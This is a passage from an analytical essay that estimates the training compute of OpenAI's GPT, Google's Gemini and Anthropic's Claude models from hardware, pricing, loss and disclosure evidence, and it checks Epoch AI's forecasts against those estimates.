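which is more than most estimates for GPT-4.5. The analyst considered that many tokens unlikely, and the losses published later make the case weaker still. A model with 12 times GPT-4o's pretraining compute should have predicted text clearly better, even if OpenAI spent that compute inefficiently, and there is no sign of such an improvement through GPT-5.2.

The comparison also depends on what counts as GPT-5's training. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) describes a unified system that answers some questions quickly and spends longer on others, so more than one model may be involved. According to an Epoch AI essay, a larger model may also have generated training data for GPT-5. If GPT-4.5 did this, some of its training compute contributed to GPT-5 without appearing in GPT-5's total. According to the same essay, total development compute, including experiments,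 was probably higher for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5.

### Why a smaller run made sense

Epoch AI explains that until about September 2024, most language models used 100 times as much compute in pretraining as in post-training. At that ratio, tripling post-training compute adds only 2% to the total, while tripling pretraining compute almost triples it. According to Epoch AI, the techniques behind reasoning models made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute.

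The 100-to-1 ratio fits Llama 3.1 405B, whose fine-tuning took about 1% as much compute as its pretraining. It can't have lasted until GPT-5 if RL grew nearly as fast as Epoch suggests. The essay cites an estimate that developers can increase this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. Starting from 1% of GPT-4o's pretraining in September 2024, 11 months at that pace would bring post-training to about 2e26 FLOP, five times GPT-4o's entire pretraining. OpenAI probably did not go that far, but the calculation shows how quickly post-training could have become a large share of training compute. The low starting point helps explain why OpenAI turned to post-training in 2024, but it is a weaker guide to how much compute GPT-5 took in 2025.

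Epoch estimates that reasoning techniques also let developers cut pretraining roughly tenfold for the same performance. In its example, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training can get an equally good model for $20 million and $2 million, about a ninth of the total cost. Epoch calls the tenfold saving a rough estimate from limited data and notes that it varies by benchmark.

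OpenAI's models offer a partial test of whether reasoning training can produce a tenfold saving in pretraining compute. Reasoning training raised the capability score by 15.5 points between GPT-4o and o1 with no change in pretraining loss, while GPT-4.5's larger pretraining raised it by only 10. o1 therefore outperformed GPT-4.5 despite having a weaker base model. The size of the saving depends on how much compute GPT-4.5 used, which is uncertain. By Epoch's list, it used only 1.7 times as much as GPT-4o, which would be poor evidence of a tenfold saving. If it used 3.1e26 FLOP, that would be eight times as much as GPT-4o, and the implied saving would be close to tenfold.

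Part of the gain comes from computation during use rather than training. Epoch AI has found that capabilities began to improve faster around the time reasoning models appeared, but heavier RL and longer reasoning arrived within the same few months, so their effects are hard to separate. One of the four measures in that analysis, based on a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Recent RL training has not focused on those conditions. Math and programming benchmarks probably also undervalue GPT-4.5's strengths. Its developers stressed its common sense, knowledge and grasp of nuance.

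Open-weight models show similar gains from work after pretraining. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared reasoning models whose base models had the same loss. Their capability scores rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall (interval 35% to 75%). By this measure, about half of recent progress did not require a better base model. Ivanov is unsure whether the result carries over to closed models such as OpenAI's.

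OpenAI did not apply the new techniques to GPT-4.5, though doing so should have produced an even better model. Epoch AI argues that this would have taken too long or used too much compute for experiments. In RL a model attempts many tasks, and both these attempts and the experiments to find out which methods work are slower and more expensive with a larger model. OpenAI could also have given a smaller model enough RL to match GPT-4.5's total compute, but Epoch thinks the company lacked the necessary tasks and data, which take time to design and collect.

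xAI's experience suggests that time was not an absolute barrier. It launched Grok 4, with RL on a very large model, 142 days after Grok 3. OpenAI had 161 days between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. But xAI devoted a 200,000-chip cluster to the job, while OpenAI had far more customers to serve. The result was also not obviously worth the expense: Transformer reports that evaluators did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Epoch's argument is therefore more convincing as a claim about value for money than about what was possible. OpenAI may also have wanted a model that was cheaper to run, though Epoch is unsure how much this mattered, since OpenAI could have distilled a larger model into a smaller one.

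Competition made waiting riskier for OpenAI. Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at programming, and many people had expected a GPT-5 as early as November 2023. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt to build GPT-5. Josh You told Transformer that he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at programming than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet, and saw this as "a big disaster." Leads had also become shorter. GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year, while o1, which Epoch AI ranks second by length of lead, led it for a little over three months. This evidence makes it plausible that OpenAI was in a hurry, but none of it comes from OpenAI's own account of the decision.

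Another explanation is that OpenAI tried to scale up pretraining and failed. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, gw (2026) calls it common knowledge that the company did not manage to do so in the two years before March 2026. The flat losses from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 fit this explanation as well as they fit Epoch's. GPT-4.5 is the main evidence against it, because its lower loss shows that OpenAI could pretrain a better base model by early 2025. The two explanations are compatible. If large pretraining runs were slow and prone to faults, as the GPT-4.5 team described, OpenAI had more reason to focus on RL.

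Epoch AI found that GPT-5 still made large gains over GPT-4 on the leading benchmarks of the time, as GPT-4 had over GPT-3. But the savings that allowed a smaller run could happen only once. When post-training takes as much compute as pretraining, tripling post-training compute doubles the total, and developers no longer have the advantage of starting from a small base. In September 2025, Epoch AI expected developers to reach that point within little more than a year. It predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5, unless OpenAI ran short of good pretraining data or RL tasks first.

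## GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's 2026 flagship

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, 13 months after GPT-5. The best available estimate of its training compute, from a newspaper article, is about 1e27 FLOP, twice Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4 and several times most estimates for GPT-4.5. The main public evidence for checking that estimate is a remark about how many chips OpenAI used.

### Where the figure comes from

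On October 15, 2026, the New York Times published *What Are Data Centers Doing? A Mind-Boggling Amount of Math*, which estimates how many calculations it took to train each generation of GPT. According to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026), the estimates run from 18 quintillion for GPT-1 in 2018 to "nearly an octillion" (just under 1e27) for Astra. Parekh also puts the growth since GPT-1 at fifty million times, which would make Astra's total 9e26 FLOP if each calculation is one FLOP.

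Parekh reports that the Times' numbers are based on Epoch AI's estimates. This second-hand account does not include Epoch's method for estimating Astra's compute or its confidence in the result. On September 22, almost three weeks after Astra came out, Epoch still described Grok 4 as the largest known training run. Perhaps Epoch estimated Astra's compute later, or considered the estimate too rough to count as known. If Epoch had to guess the length of the run, its own labels would allow for an error of at least a factor of ten either way, a range of at least 1e26 to 1e28 FLOP.

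OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, mentions "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". This suggests that both pretraining and reinforcement learning grew, but not by how much. In a briefing before the launch, Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, said that the company had for the first time used more than 100,000 GPUs for pretraining at its Stargate data centre in Texas. *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战*, an article by 吕 (2026) for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, reports his remarks and calls Astra OpenAI's largest training project to date. It is unclear whether "for the first time" refers to the site, the number of chips or both. GPT-4.5's run may have used nearly as many chips, though they would have been older and spread over several clusters.

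### Whether the hardware fits

Clark's number is a minimum, and 吕 does not report the type of chip or the length of the run. A site this new probably has Nvidia's GB200s, each as fast as 2.5 H100s, or something newer. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 GB200s would need

1e27 ÷ (100,000 × 2.5 × 9.89e14 × 0.4) ≈ 1.0e7 seconds

or 117 days. Other assumptions give quite different durations:

| Chips | Number format | Days for 1e27 FLOP at 40% utilisation |
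|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | 16-bit | 293 |
| 100,000 GB200s | 16-bit | 117 |
| 150,000 GB200s | 16-bit | 78 |
| 100,000 GB200s | 8-bit | 59 |

Except in the first row, these durations are similar to those of earlier large runs such as GPT-4's. The estimate also fits Josh You's view in early 2025 that a run of 1e27 FLOP would need at least 200,000 GPUs, since 100,000 GB200s are equivalent to 250,000 H100s.

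The hardware is also consistent with many other totals. With 100,000 GB200s in a 16-bit format, a run of 60 days at 30% utilisation comes to 3.8e26 FLOP, and one of 150 days at 50% comes to 1.6e27. Epoch may also have based its estimate on Clark's remark, in which case the two figures would agree whether or not the remark was accurate. The number of chips running at the site in the first half of 2026 and the dates of the run would settle the matter. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts the site at more than 250 times the computing power of GPT-4's cluster, but that figure describes the finished project and can't replace the chip count during the run.

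Another check is whether OpenAI had enough text. If pretraining used all 1e27 FLOP, at about 120 tokens per active parameter, the model would have about 1.2 trillion active parameters and 140 trillion training tokens. That ratio is close to the one a commenter considered compute-optimal for Llama 4 Behemoth. Epoch estimates that all public human-written text comes to about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to a quadrillion, according to Parekh. OpenAI would therefore have needed nearly half of it, or a good deal of repeated or synthetic text. That is possible, but it is one reason to suspect that reinforcement learning (RL) accounted for a substantial part of the compute.

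### What the design and the price suggest

Astra may also do more work with each parameter than earlier models. *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) discusses rumours that it is a looped transformer, in which each token passes through some of the layers more than once. Latent.Space's launch-day review, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), calls it "lightly looped". If half of the active parameters were in layers that run twice, training would take 9 operations per active parameter for each token, and the usual formula, which assumes 6, would give a result a third too low. Estimates based on chips and time do not have this problem, because the chips do the same amount of work per second whatever the design.

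OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for Astra, 2.5 times as much as for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026). If price were proportional to the number of active parameters, Astra would have 2.5 times as many as Sol. If its training data also grew 2.5 times, its pretraining would have taken about six times as much compute as Sol's.

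The price is weak evidence of the model's size. Looping would raise the cost per token without adding parameters. Astra also used a third as many tokens as Sol in Artificial Analysis' coding tests, so the cost per task was about the same. OpenAI could have set the price with that in mind, regardless of the model's size.

### The fall in pretraining loss

The pretraining losses that OpenAI published in November 2026 show that its base models improved much faster that year than before. The table below compares the two 2026 losses that 机器之心 reported with those of two older models. The capability scores are again from Anthropic's index, and the third column gives the typical probability of the correct next token.

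| Model | Loss | Typical probability | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | 0.876 | 41.6% | 137 |
| o3 (April 2025) | 0.902 | 40.6% | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 0.761 | 46.7% | 176.4 |
| Unreleased model (November 2026) | 0.732 | 48.1% | not available |

GPT-6.2 Astra's loss is 0.115 lower than GPT-4.5's. At Cotra and Denain's average pace of 0.022 a year, an improvement that large would have taken more than five years. The unreleased model's loss is another 0.029 lower, which is about the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5.

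METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, analysed the series on November 24. It found that since early 2026 OpenAI's loss had fallen about 4 to 10 times faster than before, while its models' scores on the capabilities index had not sped up as much, 机器之心 reports. The scores in the table fit this. Between GPT-4o and o3, the capability score rose by 22 points in 11 months with almost no change in loss. Between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra, it rose by 27 points in 19 months while the loss fell by 0.141. This comparison is rough because the earlier period includes the large gain from reasoning training and the later one includes most of 2025, before the loss began to fall quickly.

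One plausible explanation is that a better base model saves reasoning steps, which does not raise scores on most benchmarks. Artificial Analysis gave Astra and Sol the same score on its general index, although Astra used fewer tokens. 吕 reports that Astra completes many tasks with less explicit reasoning. According to 机器之心, OpenAI has found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out any reasoning.

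Also, OpenAI measures loss on its own code, and a model can predict code well without programming well. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra raised OpenAI's best score on Epoch's index from 162 to 166, but scored 164 on software engineering, below the 167 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

### How much of the fall came from compute

More compute, better data or better methods can all lower the loss. Compute alone probably cannot explain the fall in 2026. By the formula used for GPT-4.5, reducing the loss from 0.876 to 0.761 takes 17 times as much compute if the lowest possible loss is zero, and about 48,000 times as much if it is 0.6.

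If GPT-6.2 Astra took about 1e27 FLOP, which is a guess, the actual increase in compute over GPT-4.5 was about fivefold using an estimate of 2.1e26 for the older model, or 16-fold using the 6.4e25 on Epoch's list. Compute could therefore account for the whole fall only if the floor were close to zero, which is unrealistic because a text or program can often continue in more than one reasonable way. Doubling the formula's assumed exponent from 0.05 to 0.1 only reduces the two ratios to 4 and about 220.

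Data could account for much of the rest. A model pretrained on more code will predict OpenAI's code better, even if it predicts other text no better. Training on code written by AI models might help in the same way if OpenAI's engineers use those models to write the codebase. If the rumours are right, changes in method could include looping, which lets a model do more computation on each token before making its prediction.

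Kaplan points out that a developer can make the loss look worse without harming the finished model, for example by changing how quickly it lowers the learning rate near the end of pretraining, 机器之心 reports. Such differences between OpenAI's models could exaggerate or hide some of the improvement, but they are unlikely to produce a fall in loss this large.

For the unreleased November model, lowering the loss from 0.761 to 0.732 would take 2.2 times as much compute if the loss floor is zero and 53 times as much if it is 0.6. OpenAI may therefore have already trained a model with well over 1e27 FLOP, or it may have reached the lower loss at about the same scale with better data and methods.

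### GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra

Outsiders know less about the other models OpenAI released in 2026. If Astra was OpenAI's largest training project when it came out, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both took less compute, but how much less is hard to say. METR's finding that the loss began to fall faster in early 2026, months before Astra, suggests that at least one earlier model, plausibly GPT-5.5, already had a much better base than GPT-5.2. Training that base could have taken much more compute than training GPT-5's, but not necessarily, for the reasons above.

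It is unclear how much of GPT-6.2 Astra's training was new. OpenAI published the losses on November 22, only 80 days after GPT-6 Astra's release. That is too short for another 117-day run, unless OpenAI started it before the release. OpenAI may instead have continued training GPT-6 Astra's base model or given it more RL. Under Epoch's counting rules, GPT-6.2 Astra's total would then include all the compute used for that base. The total would be at least about 1e27 FLOP if the Times' figure is right and most of that compute went into pretraining, but the new training might be only a small part of it.

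### Epoch's forecast

Epoch AI's forecast that GPT-6 would take more training compute than GPT-4.5 was almost certainly right. Astra's estimated compute is three times even a high estimate for GPT-4.5, 3.1e26 FLOP. Even if the estimate for Astra is somewhat too high, 吕's description of Astra as OpenAI's largest training project is enough to confirm the forecast. The fall in loss also supports the forecast, though it is weaker evidence about compute.

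Epoch's prediction that GPT-6 would be larger was fairly safe, since OpenAI was adding chips quickly and had few easy savings left from shifting compute to post-training. Epoch did not say how much larger it would be. The shortages of data and RL tasks that Epoch had allowed for were evidently not severe enough to keep the run small. If gw was right that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining in the two years before March 2026, Astra shows that the company overcame the problem within about six months.

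Even so, OpenAI did not return to its old pattern of using 100 times as much compute for each whole version number. Astra was a year and a full version number late in reaching the 1e27 FLOP that Transformer gave for GPT-5. Under the old numbering, a model with 48 times GPT-4's compute would have been about GPT-4.8. The increase since GPT-4 is roughly 3x a year, below the long-run trend of 4–5x.

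## Google's Gemini models

Google does not publish the training compute of its Gemini models. It trains them on its own chips, Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), and owns a large share of the world's AI hardware. Outsiders can therefore calculate the capacity of Google's hardware more easily than the amount used to train any one model.

| Model | Introduced | Estimate (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
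| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0e25 | Epoch, from hardware details and benchmark scores |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | 1.6e25 | Epoch, from benchmark scores only |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | February 2025 | above 1e25 | Epoch's judgement |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | above 1e25 | Epoch's judgement |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 1.7e26–3.2e26 | One analyst's guess, pretraining only |
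| Gemini 4 | from September 2026 | none | |

### Gemini 1.0 Ultra

The Gemini Team's *Gemini* (2023), the technical report for the first generation, states that Google trained Ultra on TPUv4 chips. Google installs these chips in pods of 4,096, with fast connections inside each pod, and it combined pods in several data centres for the run. The report does not give the number of pods or the length of the run, and its model card lists the compute requirements as not reported.

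Outside reports put the number of chips at about 57,000 (14 pods) or 77,000. The TPUv4 has a 16-bit peak speed of 2.75e14 FLOP/s, according to Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*. In 90 days at 40% utilisation, 14 pods would perform

57,344 × 2.75e14 × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 4.9e25 FLOP

With 77,000 chips, the total would be 6.6e25 FLOP. Epoch AI estimated 5.0e25 from hardware details and benchmark scores, and other outsiders have suggested 7e25 or 8e25. The least certain input is the training duration. One month on the smaller number of chips gives 1.6e25, and six months on the larger number gives 1.3e26.

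Epoch estimates that Ultra took 5.0e25 FLOP, about 2.4 times as much compute as GPT-4. In 2023, the research firm SemiAnalysis forecast that Google would reach five times GPT-4's pretraining compute (about 1.1e26 FLOP) by the end of that year, and saw a clear path to 20 times (about 4.2e26 FLOP) by the end of 2024. If Epoch's estimate is right, Ultra took only about half the compute forecast for the end of 2023, and Google's next flagship probably took less than Ultra.

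### Gemini 1.5 Pro, a smaller successor

Epoch's estimate of the training compute for Gemini 1.5 Pro is less than a third of its estimate for Gemini Ultra. If both are right, Google replaced its best model with one that took much less compute to train, a year and a half before OpenAI did the same with GPT-5.

Gemini 1.5 Pro probably took less compute than Ultra, but the estimates alone don't prove it. Epoch's estimate for 1.5 Pro is 1.6e25 FLOP, based on benchmark scores. Such estimates are usually within a factor of five, so the true figure could be anywhere from 3.2e24 to 8e25 FLOP, and the upper end is well above Ultra's 5.0e25. If the errors are equally likely in both directions and Ultra's figure is exact, there is roughly a one in ten chance that 1.5 Pro took more compute. Ultra's figure is uncertain too, which weakens the comparison. But the benchmark method tends to overestimate newer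 models, so the true figure for 1.5 Pro is more likely to be below 1.6e25 than above it.

Google's own description is better evidence. In *Our next-generation model*, Pichai and Hassabis call 1.5 Pro a mid-size model that matches Ultra's quality "while using less compute". They don't specify whether this means training or serving, but they describe the new mixture-of-experts design as more efficient for both. Together with Epoch's estimates, this makes it likely that 1.5 Pro took less training compute than Ultra, though not that it took a third as much.

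Google's description also casts doubt on the size of the gap. If the two models perform about equally well, the benchmark method should give them similar compute estimates. The threefold difference between Epoch's estimates therefore probably comes mostly from the hardware evidence for Ultra, which relies on unconfirmed reports about the number of chips.

Gemini 1.5 Pro's name marks it as the successor to 1.0 Pro, which Google had pretrained in weeks with a fraction of the resources used for 1.0 Ultra. Gemini 1.5 Pro may well have taken more compute to train than 1.0 Pro, even though it took less than 1.0 Ultra, the previous flagship.

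### Gemini 2.0 Pro and 2.5 Pro

Epoch AI gives no figure for the training compute of Gemini 2.0 Pro or 2.5 Pro, because its benchmark method would overestimate compute for a model as recent as 2.0 Pro and does not work for reasoning models such as 2.5 Pro. Epoch infers only that both models probably took more than 1e25 FLOP, because they performed at least as well as 1.5 Pro and Google had ample hardware. According to Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page, Google released 2.0 Pro only as an experimental model, which may be one reason so little is known about it.

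Google has enough hardware to train a model with more than 1e25 FLOP easily, although owning hardware does not show that a company used it for a particular model. The Gemini Team's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that Google trained these models on several pods of 8,960 TPUv5p chips. Each pod has a peak speed of 4.1e18 FLOP/s, so at 40% utilisation one pod would pass 1e25 FLOP in about 70 days. In 100 days, two pods would reach 2.8e25 and ten would reach 1.4e26. The report does not give the number of pods, so any of these totals is possible.

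In a passage on reliability, Jouppi and colleagues compare the Gemini 2.5 run with a measurement from Gemini 1.0 "at a smaller scale". If "scale" means the number of chips and Ultra used 57,000, then Gemini 2.5 used at least seven pods. In 90 days, 57,000 of the newer chips would perform about 8.2e25 FLOP. If "scale" means total speed, four pods would be enough to exceed Ultra's cluster, and they would perform slightly more than 5e25 FLOP in 90 days. Either reading suggests that Google's largest runs had grown again after 1.5 Pro, provided that the Gemini 2.5 run was not much shorter than Ultra's.

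### Training across several data centres

Google trained both Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Gemini 2.5 across more than one data centre. Each pod, or group of pods, holds a complete copy of the model, split across its chips. The copies process different batches of data at the same time, and after each step they combine the adjustments they have calculated so that their parameters stay identical. Chips that share a copy must exchange data constantly, using the fast connections inside a pod. The copies exchange data with each other less often, so ordinary links between data centres can carry the traffic.

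All copies of the model have to finish a step before the next one begins, so a fault in one copy can delay the others. During the Gemini 2.5 run, hardware failures interrupted training several times an hour. Google's older system could wait ten minutes or more for replacement machines. The newer one drops the failed group of chips and resumes training after tens of seconds, running at about 97% of normal speed until the group recovers.

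As a result, the chips spent 93.4% of the run computing. About 4.5% of the steps were repeats, so roughly 89% of the time went into new training steps. Utilisation differs from these percentages because it also depends on how fast the chips work while computing. An outsider who used 93.4% instead of 40% in the hardware method would overestimate training compute by a factor of 2.3.

Training across sites also lets Google do a larger run than its largest data centre could support, so an estimate based on a single site could be much too low.

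### Gemini 3 Pro

Google disclosed less about Gemini 3 Pro than about either earlier generation. The hardware entry in the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* states that Google trained the model on TPUs but gives no chip generation or pod size.

One analyst estimates that Google pretrained Gemini 3 Pro with 8 to 15 times GPT-4's compute, or 1.7e26 to 3.2e26 FLOP. The analyst reasons that, because of the delay between installing chips and releasing a model trained on them, a model released in late 2025 was probably pretrained on a cluster typical of 2024. The largest clusters that year had about 100,000 H100s, enough to deliver 3.1e26 FLOP over 90 days at 40% utilisation, which is close to the top of the range. The analyst considers Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 the first models since GPT-4 that used much larger pretraining to improve capability rather than to cut costs.

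The estimate is reasonable, but it describes what a leading developer could have done at the time rather than anything known about Google. Another outside estimate puts Google's capacity at two to four data centres of 100,000 TPUv6e chips each, together about as fast as 200,000 to 400,000 H100s. These could have delivered 6e26 to 1.2e27 FLOP in 90 days. However, Jouppi and colleagues leave the TPUv6e out of their history of training supercomputers because it is focused on inference (running finished models). This makes the larger figures less convincing.

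Compute estimates based on assumed hardware can be far off. An earlier guess put Gemini 2.0 at 6e26 to 9e26 FLOP by assuming that Google had used two or three TPUv6e clusters. The technical report for that generation instead names the TPUv5p, and reaching 6e26 FLOP in 100 days would have taken more than 40 TPUv5p pods.

Google's researchers have attributed some of their progress to better pretraining, though not necessarily to more pretraining. The *Gemini 2.5* report describes a considerable gain "straight out of pre-training" and attributes it to more stable training and better optimisation. It also reports that Google used more compute for reinforcement learning, but doesn't give an amount.

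### Gemini 4

In July 2026, Google announced that it had begun its "most ambitious pre-training run yet", for Gemini 4. Chief executive Sundar Pichai told analysts that the next generation of leading models would need "much larger base models", according to 9to5Google's *What Google has teased about Gemini 4* (2026). This strongly suggests that Gemini 4 will use more pretraining compute than Gemini 3 Pro. The size of the increase can't be calculated, because Google could have increased total parameters much more than active parameters, and training compute depends on the active ones.

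Google had planned to release Gemini 3.5 Pro in June but never did. *给Gemini道歉，请自觉排队* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet APPSO, reports that limited compute and disagreements among project leaders had left programming and similar areas short of resources at the time. *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking* (Kan, Brookhart and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google quietly cancelled the model.

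Gemini 4's pretraining was under way on July 22, when Pichai spoke to analysts. About nine weeks later, DeepMind's new head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, confirmed that the model was in early post-training, according to *轮到谷歌踩油门了！Gemini 4泄漏、TPU上天、工程师因「太快」辞职* (田, 2026). Pretraining therefore ended between those dates, but Google has not said when it started, so its length is not publicly known. A 100-day run would have begun between mid-April and mid-June.

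*Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the first model of the family on September 30. Carbon followed in late October, Hydrogen on November 12 and Neon on November 18. The four releases probably do not represent four large training runs, since APPSO reports that Google adapted Hydrogen and Neon from Carbon. If those two models reuse Carbon's parameters, Epoch would count all of Carbon's pretraining compute toward each of them, although Google did that pretraining only once.

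Carbon's performance doesn't show how much compute Google used to train it either. The model ranked first on Artificial Analysis's general ranking when it came out, but Google had also changed its post-training in ways that can improve a model without any increase in FLOP. Google turned failures from its own engineers' daily programming work into new training tasks and removed tasks that the model already solved every time. When every attempt at a task gets the top score, reinforcement learning has no better attempt to favour, so the compute spent on that task is wasted.

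### A ceiling from Google's hardware

A cluster of known size at least gives an upper limit. In April 2026, Vahdat and Lohmeyer (2026), in *What’s next in Google AI infrastructure*, introduced the TPU 8t, a chip designed for training. A pod of 9,600 has a stated speed of 1.21e20 FLOP/s, or about 1.26e16 per chip, and Google's network can connect 134,000 of them in one data centre. In 100 days at 40% utilisation, they would perform

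134,000 × 1.26e16 × 0.4 × 100 × 86,400 ≈ 5.8e27 FLOP

That is almost six times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. The announcement does not state the number format for the chip's speed. The speed is 2.7 times the 8-bit peak of Ironwood, the previous training chip, which fits Google's claim of a nearly threefold improvement if both figures are for 8-bit operations. If the new figure is for 4-bit operations, 8-bit training would probably run at half that speed, and the ceiling would be 2.9e27.

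This is a ceiling for one data centre rather than an estimate for Gemini 4, because there is no evidence that Google trained Gemini 4 on such a cluster. Vahdat and Lohmeyer describe how many chips the network can connect, but not how many Google had installed, and in April the chip was not yet available to cloud customers. Google may have used Ironwood chips instead, and the same number of those would deliver only 1.1e27 FLOP in a 16-bit format. Google also says it can link more than a million TPU 8t chips across several sites, which would raise the ceiling to over 4e28 FLOP.

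Google also needs TPUs for experiments and for answering users, and it supplies many to other companies. According to Kan and colleagues, Google is selling more than 20% of the TPUs shipped between the third quarter of 2026 and the end of 2027 directly to Anthropic, in addition to the hundreds of thousands that Anthropic already rents. Parekh reports that OpenAI also plans to buy TPUs. Pichai told analysts in July that Google's first priority was giving its own leading models the chips they needed, but he did not say how many.

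## Anthropic's Claude models

Anthropic does not publish the training compute of individual Claude models, but in December 2026 it announced that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 1e26 FLOP to train. That is less than a fifth of Epoch's estimate for Grok 4 and about a tenth of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra, although Claude models were among the most capable of the year.

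### Estimates up to Claude Opus 4

Anthropic trains its models in several sizes. Haiku is the smallest, followed by Sonnet and Opus. In 2026, Anthropic added the still larger Mythos and Fable. Epoch AI's 2025 list of models trained with more than 1e25 FLOP includes five Claude models, the newest from May 2025.

| Model | Release | Estimate (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 1.6e25 | Benchmark scores |
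| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 3.6e25 | Benchmark scores |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.4e25 | Remarks about cost |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 5.0e25 | Judgement |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5e26 | Judgement |

The estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the best support, because it can be checked separately against a statement about cost. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the model cost "a few $10M's to train". At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation in a 16-bit format, $10 million buys 7.1e24 FLOP, so Epoch's estimate of 3.6e25 FLOP would cost about $50 million. At $4 an hour it would cost $100 million, which is more than "a few" tens of millions. Epoch's estimate is therefore plausible, but the true figure may well be lower. Amodei also said that no larger or more expensive model was involved in the training, so the estimate does not leave out a teacher model's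 compute.

One analyst's early guess for the same model was 7e25 to 1e26 FLOP. That much compute would have cost $100 million to $140 million even at $2 an hour per chip, so the guess was probably too high. The analyst did note that the total might be no higher than 4e25 FLOP if Anthropic paid more for its chips.

Epoch had less evidence for its estimate for Claude Opus 4 than for its ninefold range for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which started from Anthropic's remarks about cost. For Opus 4, Epoch started from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it thought had probably taken 1e25 to 4e25 FLOP, and supposed that Claude Sonnet 4 might be a scaled-up version. Opus 4 was larger again, which suggested 5e25 to 2e26 FLOP. The geometric mean of that range is 1.0e26, but Epoch listed 1.5e26, perhaps because it thought Opus 4 might be comparable in scale to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. Epoch used no information about Opus 4's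 hardware, cost or data.

### What Anthropic disclosed

Kaplan and fellow co-founder Sam McCandlish published the 1e26 limit on December 4, 2026. They said it applied to most Claude models released in 2026, including some that had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, and that many had used considerably less compute. They also said outsiders had typically overestimated the compute behind Claude models. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports that McCandlish then clarified on social media that the figure includes post-training and reinforcement learning (RL).

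Anthropic did not say which models were below the limit and gave no figure for any of them. A model described as under 1e26 FLOP could have taken 9e25 or 2e25. It is also unclear how Anthropic counted teacher models, reused base models and 8-bit operations, any of which can change a total considerably.

Anthropic's 2026 releases included at least four generations of Mythos and Fable models (Mythos Preview, Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2) and at least six smaller models (Opus 4.6, 4.8, 5 and 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5). If all six smaller models were under 1e26 FLOP, the statement about "most" models would be true even if every Mythos and Fable model exceeded that threshold.

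Some of the smaller models could also explain the remark about advancing the frontier. Opus 5.5, released in September, scored 177.4 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. That was higher than Fable 5.1's 174.6 in August and GPT-6.2 Astra's 176.4 in November, as 机器之心 reports. The comparison with OpenAI slightly favours Anthropic because it tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the public one. However, training Opus 5.5 may have taken more than 1e26 FLOP, in which case Kaplan and McCandlish must have meant other models.

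The disclosure covers only 2026, so it does not directly contradict Epoch's estimate of 1.5e26 FLOP for Opus 4. But if Anthropic built one of the 2026 models below the 1e26 FLOP limit by training Opus 4's base model further, Opus 4's pretraining must also have been below the limit, because the new model's total would include it. If Anthropic pretrained a new base for the 2026 Opus models, the disclosure tells us nothing about Opus 4's compute.

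Anthropic had the money for larger runs than these. A run of 1e26 FLOP costs about $140 million at $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

### How one estimate came out four times too high

Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed compute estimates on the forum LessWrong, had guessed that Anthropic initially pretrained the Opus 4 models with 3e26 FLOP in an 8-bit format. He now thinks Opus 4.5 to 4.8 probably used less than 1e26 FLOP, and he explains which assumptions he changed in a reply to backslashN.

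The original guess assumed a cluster of about 50,000 H100s. In an 8-bit format, an H100 has a peak speed of about 1.98e15 FLOP/s, so at 40% utilisation the run would have lasted

3e26 ÷ (50,000 × 1.98e15 × 0.4) ≈ 7.6e6 seconds

or 88 days. Nesov had expected developers to adopt 8-bit training partly because of Nvidia's newer Rubin chips, which run 8-bit operations 4.4 times as fast as 16-bit ones. On older chips the ratio is about two.

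He now guesses that Anthropic used 16-bit operations and the equivalent of about 25,000 H100s. Each change halves the estimate. Over the same 88 days, the four combinations give these totals:

| Cluster | 8-bit format (FLOP) | 16-bit format (FLOP) |
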